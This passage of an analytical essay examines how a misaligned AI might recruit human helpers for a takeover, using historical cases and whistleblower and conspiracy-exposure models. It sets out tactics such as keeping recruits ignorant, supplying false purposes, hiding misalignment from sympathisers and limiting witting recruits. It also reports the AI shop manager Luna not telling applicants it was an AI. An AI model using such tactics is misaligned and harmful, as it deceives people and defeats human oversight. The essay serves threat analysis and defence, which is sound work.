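On 13 February 2017, two women approached Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport and put a nerve agent on his face. He died soon afterwards. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said they thought they were playing a prank for a hidden-camera show. Men posing as producers had previously paid them to play similar pranks on strangers.

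Malaysian prosecutors argued that the women knew what they were doing, and in 2018 a judge found enough evidence for the murder trial to continue. In March 2019 the prosecutors dropped the charge against Siti. Huong pleaded guilty to a lesser offence the following month and left prison in May. No court settled whether the women's story was true. A knowing assassin would probably have stayed away from the airport, but Huong returned there two days after the killing and the police caught her.

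If the recruits told the truth, they were wrong about who employed them, what he wanted and what they were doing. Withholding the purpose would not have been enough, because few people would touch a stranger's face for no reason. The organisers had to supply a false purpose that made the request seem normal, and use earlier pranks to make it familiar, all for a few seconds of unskilled work.

Several North Korean suspects left Malaysia on the day of the killing. The two women were the only people who stood trial, and they spent about two years in prison, facing a possible death sentence for most of that time. As in Krook's anonymous-user scenario, the police could find the workers but not the people who had planned it.

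The women's ignorance did not protect the plan for long either. They had not prepared to escape, and once they learned what had happened, they had no reason to protect the supposed producers. This mattered little to the organisers, who needed the women only once and could fly home, but it would matter more to an AI that needed the same people again or couldn't move its servers.

### What ignorance costs the employer

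The Oak Ridge operators could work well in ignorance because their supervisors knew which readings to aim for. Other people on the Manhattan Project needed to know more. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and found that the staff planned to handle enriched uranium in ways that could set off a nuclear chain reaction, because nobody had told them of the danger. Richard Feynman, who went there afterwards to help make the plants safe, recalled that the army at first didn't want him to explain the physics. The army relented when he said his laboratory could not otherwise take responsibility for the plants' safety.

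That laboratory was Los Alamos, in New Mexico, where scientists designed the bomb itself. Its associate director, Edward Condon, resigned after about six weeks in 1943, largely because of Groves's secrecy rules. The director, Robert Oppenheimer, held regular meetings where scientists from different groups could discuss the whole project. Groves disliked them but tolerated them.

Feynman also led a group of young technicians who did calculations on punched-card machines. At first nobody told them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. Then Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the project to them. They began to invent better methods and to work at night without supervision, and finished nine problems in the next three months. Feynman recalled this some thirty years later, and his arrival as their new leader may also have helped. But technicians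 who didn't know what a calculation was for would have had trouble working out which steps they could safely change.

This openness also made spying easier. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, knew enough about the design to give the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb, which a woman who had only watched dials at Oak Ridge could not have done.

An AI might avoid some of this trade-off. Los Alamos had to put hundreds of specialists in touch because no one person could do all the thinking. A capable enough AI could combine the pieces itself and give each worker precise instructions, as in Cotra's earpiece example. But it would still depend on workers to notice things it hadn't anticipated. Nobody at Oak Ridge could have warned Los Alamos about the danger Segrè found, because they didn't know it was a danger.

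The AI could also give specialists a false purpose instead of none. This would work best where the false and real purposes required the same work. Engineers who thought they were building a data centre for a drug company would probably build it just as well, since a drug company and a misaligned AI both need reliable power and cooling. The engineers' initiative would become a problem where the two purposes required different work. A drug company would want its staff to be able to shut the computers down in an emergency, and good engineers would make sure they could. If the AI wanted a different design, it would have to ask for one, and the engineers might wonder why.

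Specialists can sometimes infer what a project is for from very little evidence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists who worked on nuclear fission had stopped publishing in the journals. Without ever having seen Oak Ridge or Los Alamos, he concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. He could do this because he knew the field, and an AI that hired someone for expert knowledge would be hiring someone with the same ability.

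If an unwitting recruit worked out the truth, the AI would have little hold over him. In the previous section's example, the early AI paid a wage worth 2, while reporting the AI was worth 4.5. It would not have promised an unwitting recruit anything after a takeover, so he would have even less reason to stay than one who had known from the start. The stronger AI's recruit might still stay, but only if he also learned that it could punish him.

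Until a recruit learned that he was working for a misaligned AI, he would have no motive to betray it. He also couldn't use much of his skill on its behalf, because he wouldn't know what the work was for. When Mehmed asked for a gun that could break the walls of Constantinople, Urban could draw on what he knew about those walls. Had Mehmed ordered a large bronze tube and refused to explain why, Urban could have cast one, but he couldn't have told Mehmed whether it was strong enough for its purpose.

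## What people do once they understand what they are serving

A recruit may know from the start that he is serving a misaligned AI, or he may work it out halfway through the job. The protection view predicts that in either case most people would refuse to work for it, because they would be helping to defeat themselves.

### Reasons to refuse and reasons to help

Ismail lost nothing when Xiangyang fell, but someone who helped a misaligned AI take over would lose his say in the future, and so would his children.

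The engineers had also submitted to a master before anyone asked them to attack a particular city. They were already serving Abaqa when he sent them to China, so going was ordinary and refusing would have been rebellion. Someone who gets an offer from an AI has not submitted to it. His obligations to his family, employer and country all count against accepting, and he can refuse without being disloyal to anyone. His conscience might lead him to refuse even if he expected to profit.

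But the shared loss may influence people less than it should. In the payoff model, it affected a selfish recruit's choice only to the extent that his own work made a takeover more likely. Someone with one small job will usually think that the job makes no difference to whether a takeover happens.

He also has to believe that a takeover is possible. If he thinks the AI is just a chatbot making grandiose claims, its promises and threats won't sway him, but its aims won't horrify him either. He could know exactly what it wants and still work for it, as he might for any eccentric client who paid him.

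Others might take it seriously and want the money anyway. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, was in debt when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He knew whom he was dealing with and could foresee what would happen to the agents he named. The Soviets executed about ten of them and paid him roughly $2.5 million. But Ames was putting other people's lives at risk, and he expected to go on living comfortably in America himself.

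Grievance is a less dependable motive. Many of the Mongols' catapult crews in northern China joined them out of grievance, but Philelpho, at Rhodes, reported the man who tried to exploit his resentment. A person who hated his employer or his government might help an AI damage it, especially if he didn't think about what would happen afterward.

### Joseph Rotblat and the colleagues who stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the work on the atomic bomb because he feared Germany would build one first. He thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner at Los Alamos in March 1944 at which General Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviets were then allies, and thousands of them were dying every day on the Eastern Front. Rotblat felt he was taking part in a betrayal.

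He stayed for another nine months and asked to leave only towards the end of the year, when it had become clear that the Germans had given up on their own bomb. Even the scientist best known for quitting kept working long after he heard about a purpose that appalled him, because his original reason for doing the work still seemed valid.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and he wondered why they didn't leave too. The reason they gave most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. They put off any argument about using the bomb until after the test. Some put it off until the end of the war, because they thought the bomb would save American lives by making Japan surrender quickly. Others agreed that the project should stop but worried about their careers. By Rotblat's account, all these people belonged to a minority with a social conscience,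 and most scientists were content to let someone else decide what to do with their work.

In the obituary *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once Germany was out of the race to build a bomb. Los Alamos alone had hundreds of scientists, so that is a very low rate of refusal, but it leaves out people who never joined and people who objected without resigning. Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain nuclear fission, turned down an invitation to work on the bomb. In July 1945, 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first making the terms of surrender public. It may be easier to refuse an invitation than to leave work already started. If so, a misaligned AI would get more cooperation from people who discovered its aims late than from people who heard them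 at the outset.

State coercion explains little of why the scientists stayed. They could resign, as Condon had done over the secrecy rules, though the authorities made leaving unpleasant for Rotblat. Security officers had compiled a dossier claiming that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. It contained dates and details that he could easily disprove, and the intelligence chief admitted that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and James Chadwick, who led the British scientists, agreed to say that Rotblat was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

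Coercion may therefore help explain why nobody followed him, since his colleagues did not hear his reasons at the time. An AI without territory could not order a recruit to keep quiet, but recruits who never met wouldn't hear each other's reasons either.

Curiosity and ambition can keep people working without an army to force them, so an AI could benefit from both. However, the scientists at Los Alamos worked for elected governments in a war they wanted to win. Many of those who stayed had a respectable argument for it, and a recruit who knew he was serving a misaligned AI would need a different one. Forty years later, Rotblat wasn't sure he would behave any better if a similar situation arose.

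### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group with no state behind it, persuaded trained scientists to make weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on a study that included interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. Chizuo Matsumoto, who later called himself Shoko Asahara, founded the group as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. It had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, when it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) reports that most of the officials and experts its staff interviewed put the worldwide total between 40,000 and 60,000.

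Asahara led his followers to killing gradually. In 1985 he predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers would help to prevent. Later he taught that nobody could prevent it but that only Aum's members would survive, and eventually that they should bring it on. The violence grew in a similar way. In late 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret to avoid the authorities' attention. Early the next year, the dead man's best friend lost faith and tried to leave, and members killed him. A few months later they killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son.

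Each crime made the next one easier and leaving harder, because the people involved could now go to prison. Bleek thinks this kept members of the inner circle in the group as the violence escalated. Kazuaki Okazaki, one of the men who killed the lawyer's family, did leave soon afterwards, but he gave himself up to the police only after the subway attack more than five years later.

About a dozen people in Aum's inner circle, roughly one in 800 of its Japanese members, carried out the attacks and murders. Ordinary members staffed the places where Aum made its weapons, but many of them probably didn't know what they were helping with. So Aum never needed thousands of people who understood the plan and agreed with it.

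Aum used a lot of coercion too. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* records that in 1994 it was killing dissidents and kidnapping members who tried to flee. That helps explain why people stayed in the later years, but not why they joined. Asahara attracted thousands of followers before the first murder, and the people who later did the kidnapping and killing were followers too. He could enforce his will because they were devoted to him. An AI that can't physically coerce anyone could conceivably gain the same power through people who already believed in it.

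Aum's members thought they would survive the catastrophe, which gave them a reason to help that most recruits would lack. An AI might make a similar promise to its helpers, but they would have to trust it as completely as Aum's members trusted Asahara. He had years to win that trust, and he lived among his closest followers. Aum is also famous because it was so unusual. Many other groups have had a charismatic leader and a prophecy of doom without trying to kill strangers, and nobody knows how many leaders with aims like Asahara's failed to recruit any scientists.

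### Biopreparat and its defectors

The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme on a far larger scale, in breach of a treaty it signed in 1972. Alibek (1999), formerly first deputy director of Biopreparat, the programme's civilian arm, told the US Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees at 40 sites. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* cites higher figures from him, with some 40,000 people at Biopreparat, including about 9,000 scientists and engineers, and about 70,000 in the whole programme. The Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* (2007) reports that he told American intelligence agencies there were at least 30,000 scientists, a figure that probably includes other staff. These numbers are only a rough guide, since so many of them come from one man.

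Very few of these scientists defected. The Federation of American Scientists names two who did, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992, and mentions others whose identities remain secret. Two out of 9,000 is one in 4,500, so counting the unnamed defectors, the true share must be somewhat higher. Pasechnik is the only named defector who left before the Soviet Union broke up.

Some employees may not have understood enough to object. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) explains that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about decisions at the top. But its scientists heard a good deal from military colleagues while working or relaxing with them.

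Alibek certainly understood what he was serving. In PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon*, he calls himself "a strong supporter of this program" and says he felt a duty to keep American and British scientists from finding out what it did. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he recalls that he had trained as a doctor. The government he served saw no conflict between a doctor's oath and preparing to spread disease, and for a long time neither did he. He also believed the United States had a similar programme, until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one.

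By the time he fled, he had lost his belief in the programme, but he also had good reason to be afraid. According to The Independent, he resigned from the army after that trip and went home to Kazakhstan, hoping to work for the newly independent country. He found that its leaders were interested in biological weapons too. The KGB, the Soviet security service, wanted to talk to him, and somebody was following him.

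State coercion explains a large part of the shortage of defectors. Soviet citizens could not freely leave the country, and those who escaped often had relatives within reach of the KGB. An AI without territory could not close a border to keep its workers in. According to the Federation of American Scientists, more than half of Biopreparat's scientific staff left when the Soviet state collapsed, and many went to better laboratories in the West. This is consistent with coercion having held them, but the programme was also shrinking, so many may have left because they needed a job.

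A Russian scientist could still be prosecuted after 1991 for objecting in public. *Post Soviet Sakharovs* (Waller, 2016) describes the case of Vil Mirzayanov, who worked at a secret chemical weapons laboratory in Moscow. He learned that the military was developing a new weapon with little regard for public safety and in violation of the country's international commitments. He criticised this in a newspaper article in September 1992, and the authorities prosecuted him.

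Coercion does less to explain why people worked well. In the late 1930s the Soviet secret police arrested many microbiologists to get their expertise cheaply, and made them work in groups of imprisoned specialists. These scientists are perhaps the closest modern equivalent of captured engineers. Zilinskas reports that after their release, some willingly kept working at the institutions where they had been prisoners. "Willingly" is hard to interpret under Stalin, when the police could always arrest them again. But Alibek's enthusiasm half a century later looks genuine, and it came from loyalty to his country and a false belief about its enemy. An AI would have no country to be loyal to, but it could still spread false beliefs about an enemy, particularly if it posed as one side's ally.

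### Working on AI and working for it

None of the specialists at Los Alamos, Aum or Biopreparat expected to be among the losers. The Los Alamos physicists wanted their countries to win the war, Aum's specialists thought they would survive, and the Soviet scientists were making weapons for use abroad. Recruits who understood that they too would lose in an AI takeover would have a reason to stop that these specialists lacked.

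AI researchers come closer to his position. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Many people evidently keep working in a field they think could kill them. They can justify this by saying that the disaster may never happen, that someone else would do the work anyway, or that their own contribution might make AI safer. Nobody had asked them to serve an AI they knew was misaligned, and knowing that would rule out at least the last justification. But the survey is a reason not to assume that people will refuse any work that endangers everyone.

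Andon Market, a San Francisco shop, bears on the milder question of whether people will take orders from an AI when they know that it is one. Andon Labs put an AI agent called Luna, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, in charge of the shop. Luna interviewed applicants by phone and didn't always tell them it was an AI unless they asked. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports Luna's explanation that mentioning it in the job listing would "likely deter good applicants". According to Moneywise, Felix Johnson, one of the first two people Luna hired, told reporters that he had been wary because of AI scams. He took the job anyway, and was greeting customers and restocking shelves when the reporters for Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) visited in April.

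In August the experiment made headlines because Luna had dismissed a worker. Luna was less decisive than the title of TIME's report, Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026), suggests. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had responded with warnings and extra training. It had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Only then did Luna recommend dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

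Luna was still running the shop with human staff after the dismissal, according to KQED's December podcast episode *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026). These workers weren't necessarily AI enthusiasts, since Luna had turned down computer science students who applied out of curiosity and had no retail experience.

People working for an AI still thought for themselves. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, an AI agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays that the baristas set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf that showed customers Mona's strangest purchases.

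We can infer little about takeover from any of this. Andon Market sells books and candles. Its staff know which company is behind Luna, and that company employs them, guarantees their pay and says it would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," the company announced when the shop opened, according to Fortune. Accepting an AI manager on those terms is different from helping a takeover. The shop does suggest that people won't refuse a job merely because an AI gives the orders. If recruits turned down a misaligned AI, it would have to be because of its goals, which they would have to know or guess.

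### What AI can talk people into

A recruit who objected at first might change his mind after talking to the AI. Research on how far AI models can change people's opinions has mostly concerned politics. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 different models. Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual helped much less. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

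Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, tested chatbots before real elections. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about ten points.

Those are large effects for a short conversation about politics, but they leave most people on the side where they started. A voter also gives up very little by changing his mind. Someone asked to help a misaligned AI would be risking prison and his family's future, so he would probably be harder to persuade. But the experiments mostly measured opinions after a single conversation, while an AI could talk to a recruit every day for months. Newer models may also argue better than the ones studied. Researchers couldn't ethically test how many people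 an AI could talk into a serious crime, so the political results give only a rough idea of how persuasive it could be.

### Attachment to an AI

Some people might help an AI because they cared about it, whatever they thought of its plans. Users already grow attached to particular models. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many people found warm and friendly, with GPT-5. Some users wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner, and within days OpenAI gave paying customers the old model back. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users by then, so that share could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

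They campaigned by complaining, signing petitions and cancelling subscriptions, as customers of any company might. Campaigning to keep a product takes little effort and harms nobody. Breaking the law for an AI is a much bigger step, and helping one take power is bigger still. Most people who are fond of a chatbot would presumably be upset to learn that it wanted to rule them, and might feel more betrayed than people with no attachment to it.

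Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, took greater risks for an AI in 2022. He had worked on testing LaMDA, one of Google's chatbots, which gave him some inside access that ordinary users lack, and he became convinced that it was a person with rights. He invited a lawyer to represent it, spoke to congressional staff about what he saw as Google's unethical conduct, and published his conversations with LaMDA. Google dismissed him.

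But Lemoine did all this openly, because he thought he was protecting someone vulnerable, and LaMDA could not have taken over anything. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had reached his conclusions. If that was right, devotion like his was very rare among people who understood the technology. Later models hold far better conversations, so such devotion could be more common now.

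### People who want AI in charge

A person can also favour AI rule without feeling anything for a particular AI. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that AIs will inevitably succeed humanity. He thinks people should prepare for this and not fear it. People who hold that view may regard the loss of human control, which they would share, as the next stage of evolution, and feel about AIs roughly as parents feel about children who will outlive them.

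In *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026), Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, then said humans should stay in charge. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it do a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

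The report says only that "some" employees hold this view, which could mean a handful. These employees may expect a handover without welcoming it, or they may welcome one but want it to happen gradually, with public consent, and only after researchers have shown that the AI can be trusted. A takeover by a misaligned AI would meet none of those conditions, so many of these people might be among the first to oppose it.

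The danger is that they could be wrong about a particular AI. Someone who would gladly give power to a wise and benevolent AI would also help a misaligned one if he believed it was wise and benevolent. The AI would have to hide its misalignment from him, but it would not have to bribe him, threaten him or hide its ambition to rule. Misalignment is much easier to hide from someone who already hopes to be convinced. He might see the authorities as the obstacle and himself as a man of conscience, as Lemoine did.

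Very few of the Mongols' engineers can have served for a reason like this. Even the men who left the Jin to join Chinggis could see how he treated people who had already joined him. No misaligned AI has ruled anyone, so a willing collaborator would have no comparable record to judge it by.

A willing collaborator inside an AI company would be much more useful to a misaligned AI than a shop assistant or a courier, because he might be able to change its security settings or its training. But trying to recruit him would be risky. Employees of AI companies know better than almost anyone what misalignment looks like, and if the AI approached the wrong one, it would reveal itself to someone who knew whom to tell.

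## Whether one person's report could stop an AI

When Jörg of Nuremberg escaped to Venice, the Ottomans lost a gunsmith, but the sultan kept his army and could look for a replacement. Jörg could tell the Venetians about the guns he had worked on, though they already knew the sultan had an army.

A misaligned AI that was still hiding from its developers would have much more to lose. If a recruit's report led people to the computers it ran on, they could switch the AI off and end the attempt. At Rhodes, the pasha's army camped in full view of the walls, so reporting its presence could not have harmed it. The plot to murder d'Aubusson did depend on secrecy, and it collapsed once Philelpho told him.

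Philelpho knew who the agents were and what they planned, and he worked for the man they meant to kill. D'Aubusson believed him and had soldiers who could act before the agents did. A recruit today could lack any of these advantages.

### What an effective report needs

To stop an AI by reporting it, a recruit has to know something revealing about it. A courier who had delivered one box might prompt a fraud inquiry, but he couldn't tell anyone which AI was responsible or where it ran. A technician who had installed its servers could tell investigators much more.

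The recruit also needs someone to tell. Any police station would take a statement, but the officer might not know what to do with it. The security team at the AI's developer would understand it better, but the recruit might not know which company that is.

Somebody also has to believe the person's report. Officials probably already hear from people whose chatbots have told them about secret plans, and a true report could look much the same at first. Even a well-placed expert with evidence can go unheard. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) recounts how Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors at the FBI between 1992 and 1997 about unsound forensic tests. They ignored him, and courts relied on the tests to imprison innocent people before the scandal became public in 1998.

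Finally, the people who believe the report have to be able to stop the AI in time. Whitehurst's warning about the FBI laboratory took six years to have much effect. A misaligned AI might use a delay like that to make itself impossible to shut down, which the laboratory was not trying to do.

### The chance that at least one report succeeds

Let *n* be the number of witting recruits, *q* the chance that each of them reports the AI, and *r* the chance that someone believes a report and acts on it in time. Each recruit then has a chance of *q·r* of making an effective report. If the recruits are independent of each other, the chance that none of them makes one is (1 − *q·r*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one does is

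1 − (1 − *q·r*)^*n*.

Suppose an AI has 20 recruits who know they are working for it, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. If every report works, the chance of at least one working report is 64 per cent, even though each recruit is very likely to keep quiet. If only one report in five works, the chance falls to 18 per cent.

| Witting recruits (*n*) | Chance each reports (*q*) | Chance a report works (*r*) | Chance of at least one effective report |
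|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 100% | 64% |
| 20 | 5% | 40% | 33% |
| 20 | 5% | 20% | 18% |
| 2 | 5% | 20% | 2% |
| 100 | 5% | 20% | 63% |

Nobody has measured *q* or *r* for this situation. Five per cent would be far too high for people as tightly controlled as Biopreparat's scientists, but could be much too low for people who have just learned that their client wants to rule them.

If each recruit who knows the truth has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it (*q*), and each report has a 20 per cent chance of working (*r*), the AI could take on 68 such recruits before an effective report became more likely than not. An AI that kept most of its workers ignorant might need only two or three who knew the truth, and they would pose very little risk to it. Governments can raise *r*, though. Doubling *r* helps just as much as doubling *q*, and governments may find it easier to train officials than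 to change the minds of people they have never met.

The recruits may not be independent, which could make the true figure lower or higher. Suppose that *r* is 20 per cent because there is a one-in-five chance that the authorities act on every such report, and otherwise they ignore them all. The chance for 20 recruits is then a fifth of 64 per cent, or 13 per cent instead of 18, because if one report is ignored, the others would be too. The AI might also choose recruits who all trusted it or all needed money badly, so that if one kept quiet, the rest probably would as well.

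But reports can also support each other. Suppose that officials act on a single report one time in five but always act when they receive two or more that match. The chance that they act is then 34 per cent for the same 20 recruits. An investigator could notice that two recruits had described the same client, even if the recruits had never met. A service called Psst tries to match such reports. People can deposit encrypted information with it and ask to be contacted only if others raise similar concerns.

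### How long conspiracies stay secret

Grimes used a similar formula to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the idea that NASA faked the moon landings. His *p* is the chance that any one conspirator exposes the secret in a given year, on purpose or by accident. With *N* conspirators, the chance that at least one of them does so in a year is *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that the secret is out after *t* years is then

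*L* = 1 − e^(−*φt*).

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders had exposed, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. For PRISM, the internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, 30,000 people had kept the secret for six years, which gives a *p* of about 4 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis, gives almost the same rate, with 6,700 people over 25 years. The FBI scandal, with 500 people over six years, gives a rate about 60 times higher.

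Even at the lowest rate, a moon-landing hoax that involved NASA's 411,000 workers would have had a 95 per cent chance of being exposed within four years. To keep the risk of exposure below 5 per cent for five years, a conspiracy could include at most about 2,500 people.

These results are reassuring about huge conspiracies, but a misaligned AI might need only a small one. A conspiracy of 20 people would have a 0.04 per cent chance of exposure in five years at Grimes's lowest rate, and about 2.4 per cent at his highest.

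The head counts make these figures very uncertain. Grimes deliberately overcounted to favour the conspirators. His 30,000 for PRISM was the entire staff of the National Security Agency, most of whom probably knew nothing about it. For the FBI he counted the whole forensic staff, although only 28 agents worked on microscopic hair analysis, the best-known part of the scandal. If only those 28 had known, the same calculation would give an annual rate of about 0.4 per cent per person, and 20 conspirators would have roughly a one-in-three chance of exposure in five years. That chance is more than 800 times the lowest estimate for a group that size.

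Grimes's choice of cases has the opposite bias. He could study only secrets that came out, which may make people look worse at keeping them than they are. He accepts this but thinks his inflated counts of conspirators more than make up for it. The model also leaves out how conspirators affect each other, and uses a single average for people with very different motives.

The 2016 formula also has a mathematical fault. When conspirators die off, the calculated chance that the secret has come out eventually starts to fall, which is impossible because a leak can't be undone. In a 2021 paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes instead added up the risk over time. This doesn't change the results for a group of constant size, so the figures above still hold.

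Grimes dated each exposure to when the public learned the secret, not to when somebody first complained. His *p* is therefore closer to a yearly version of *q·r* than to *q*. The low rates may partly reflect people like Whitehurst, who spoke up for years without success. People also raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but it continued until Peter Buxtun exposed it in 1972.

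### How often tips expose fraud

Fraud at work provides much more data. Every two years, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners publishes a study of cases its members have investigated. In the 2026 edition, tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, according to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026). CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* adds that the study covered 2,402 cases and that 55 per cent of the tips came from employees. Employees' tips therefore exposed nearly a quarter of the frauds. Tips exposed almost three times as many frauds as internal audits, the next most common method.

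Outsiders could also report an AI. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), customers supplied 21 per cent of the tips and vendors 11 per cent. Landlords, suppliers and bank clerks who dealt with an AI's front company might likewise notice something wrong, so more people could expose the AI than just the recruits who knew they were working for it.

Having somewhere to report also seems to help. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022* (2022) found that frauds typically lasted 12 months at organisations with a hotline and 18 months at those without one. The typical loss was $100,000 with a hotline and $200,000 without. Organisations that set up hotlines may also be better run in other ways, so hotlines may not account for the whole difference.

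These studies show that tips are the most common way fraud comes to light. But because they cover only discovered frauds, they don't show how likely a person who knows about a fraud is to report it. An employee who reports a thieving colleague has also usually done nothing wrong himself, unlike many witting recruits.

Even with all these tips, the typical fraud in the 2026 study went on for a year before anyone detected it. A company can usually survive a year of theft, but a misaligned AI might become too strong to stop in less than a year.

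### Where a recruit could report

People inside AI companies have complained that the law gives them little protection. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay on the conquistadors, worked at OpenAI until 2024. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, and that many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

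The European Union now has the broadest protection. Since 2 August 2026, its Whistleblowing Directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. According to an overview by Koivula and Koch, the Directive protects freelancers, subcontractors and suppliers as well as employees, along with relatives and colleagues who might suffer for a whistleblower's report. Whistleblowers need only reasonable cause to believe that their information is true. They can go straight to the authorities, or to the press if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. But it is unclear whether the Directive covers risks from an AI that a company uses only internally, as it might use a misaligned AI during the months when that AI is most vulnerable.

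The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to an AI provider, and lets officials ask them follow-up questions without learning who they are. Someone an AI hired through a website might not have such a connection. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes a separate complaint tool, open to anyone, that he could use instead. Neither tool works like an emergency line. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that whistleblowers can expect to hear what the Commission has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

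California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is narrower. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects employees but not contractors, even though AI companies often hire contractors to test their models for dangerous behaviour. Any employee has protection when reporting a breach of the law. Only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents have protection when reporting a catastrophic risk that involves no breach, and the law doesn't make clear which employees those are.

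California law could treat an AI that evaded its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, but only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An employee might find that hard to judge. His report would go to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. So a Californian whistleblower might keep his job without anyone acting on his warning.

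Federal protection was still a proposal in August 2026. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill from six U.S. senators of both parties, would cover independent contractors and anyone who reported a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, whether or not it was illegal. A whistleblower who lost his job could get it back, with double his lost pay. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) wants the bill to protect people who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

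Three further proposals on advanced AI were before Congress by 4 December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. If one became law, someone reporting a misaligned AI would have an obvious place to go, with the power to act on the report.

Even the broadest of these laws is poorly suited to a hired outsider. They mostly protect jobs and contracts, and someone who does occasional errands for an anonymous client has little of either to lose. The Senate bill defines an employer as any "person" who pays for work, which would include a front company but probably not an AI acting for itself. Protection from dismissal also wouldn't help a witting recruit with his bigger worries, such as prison or what the AI might do to him.

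### The Medicare breach

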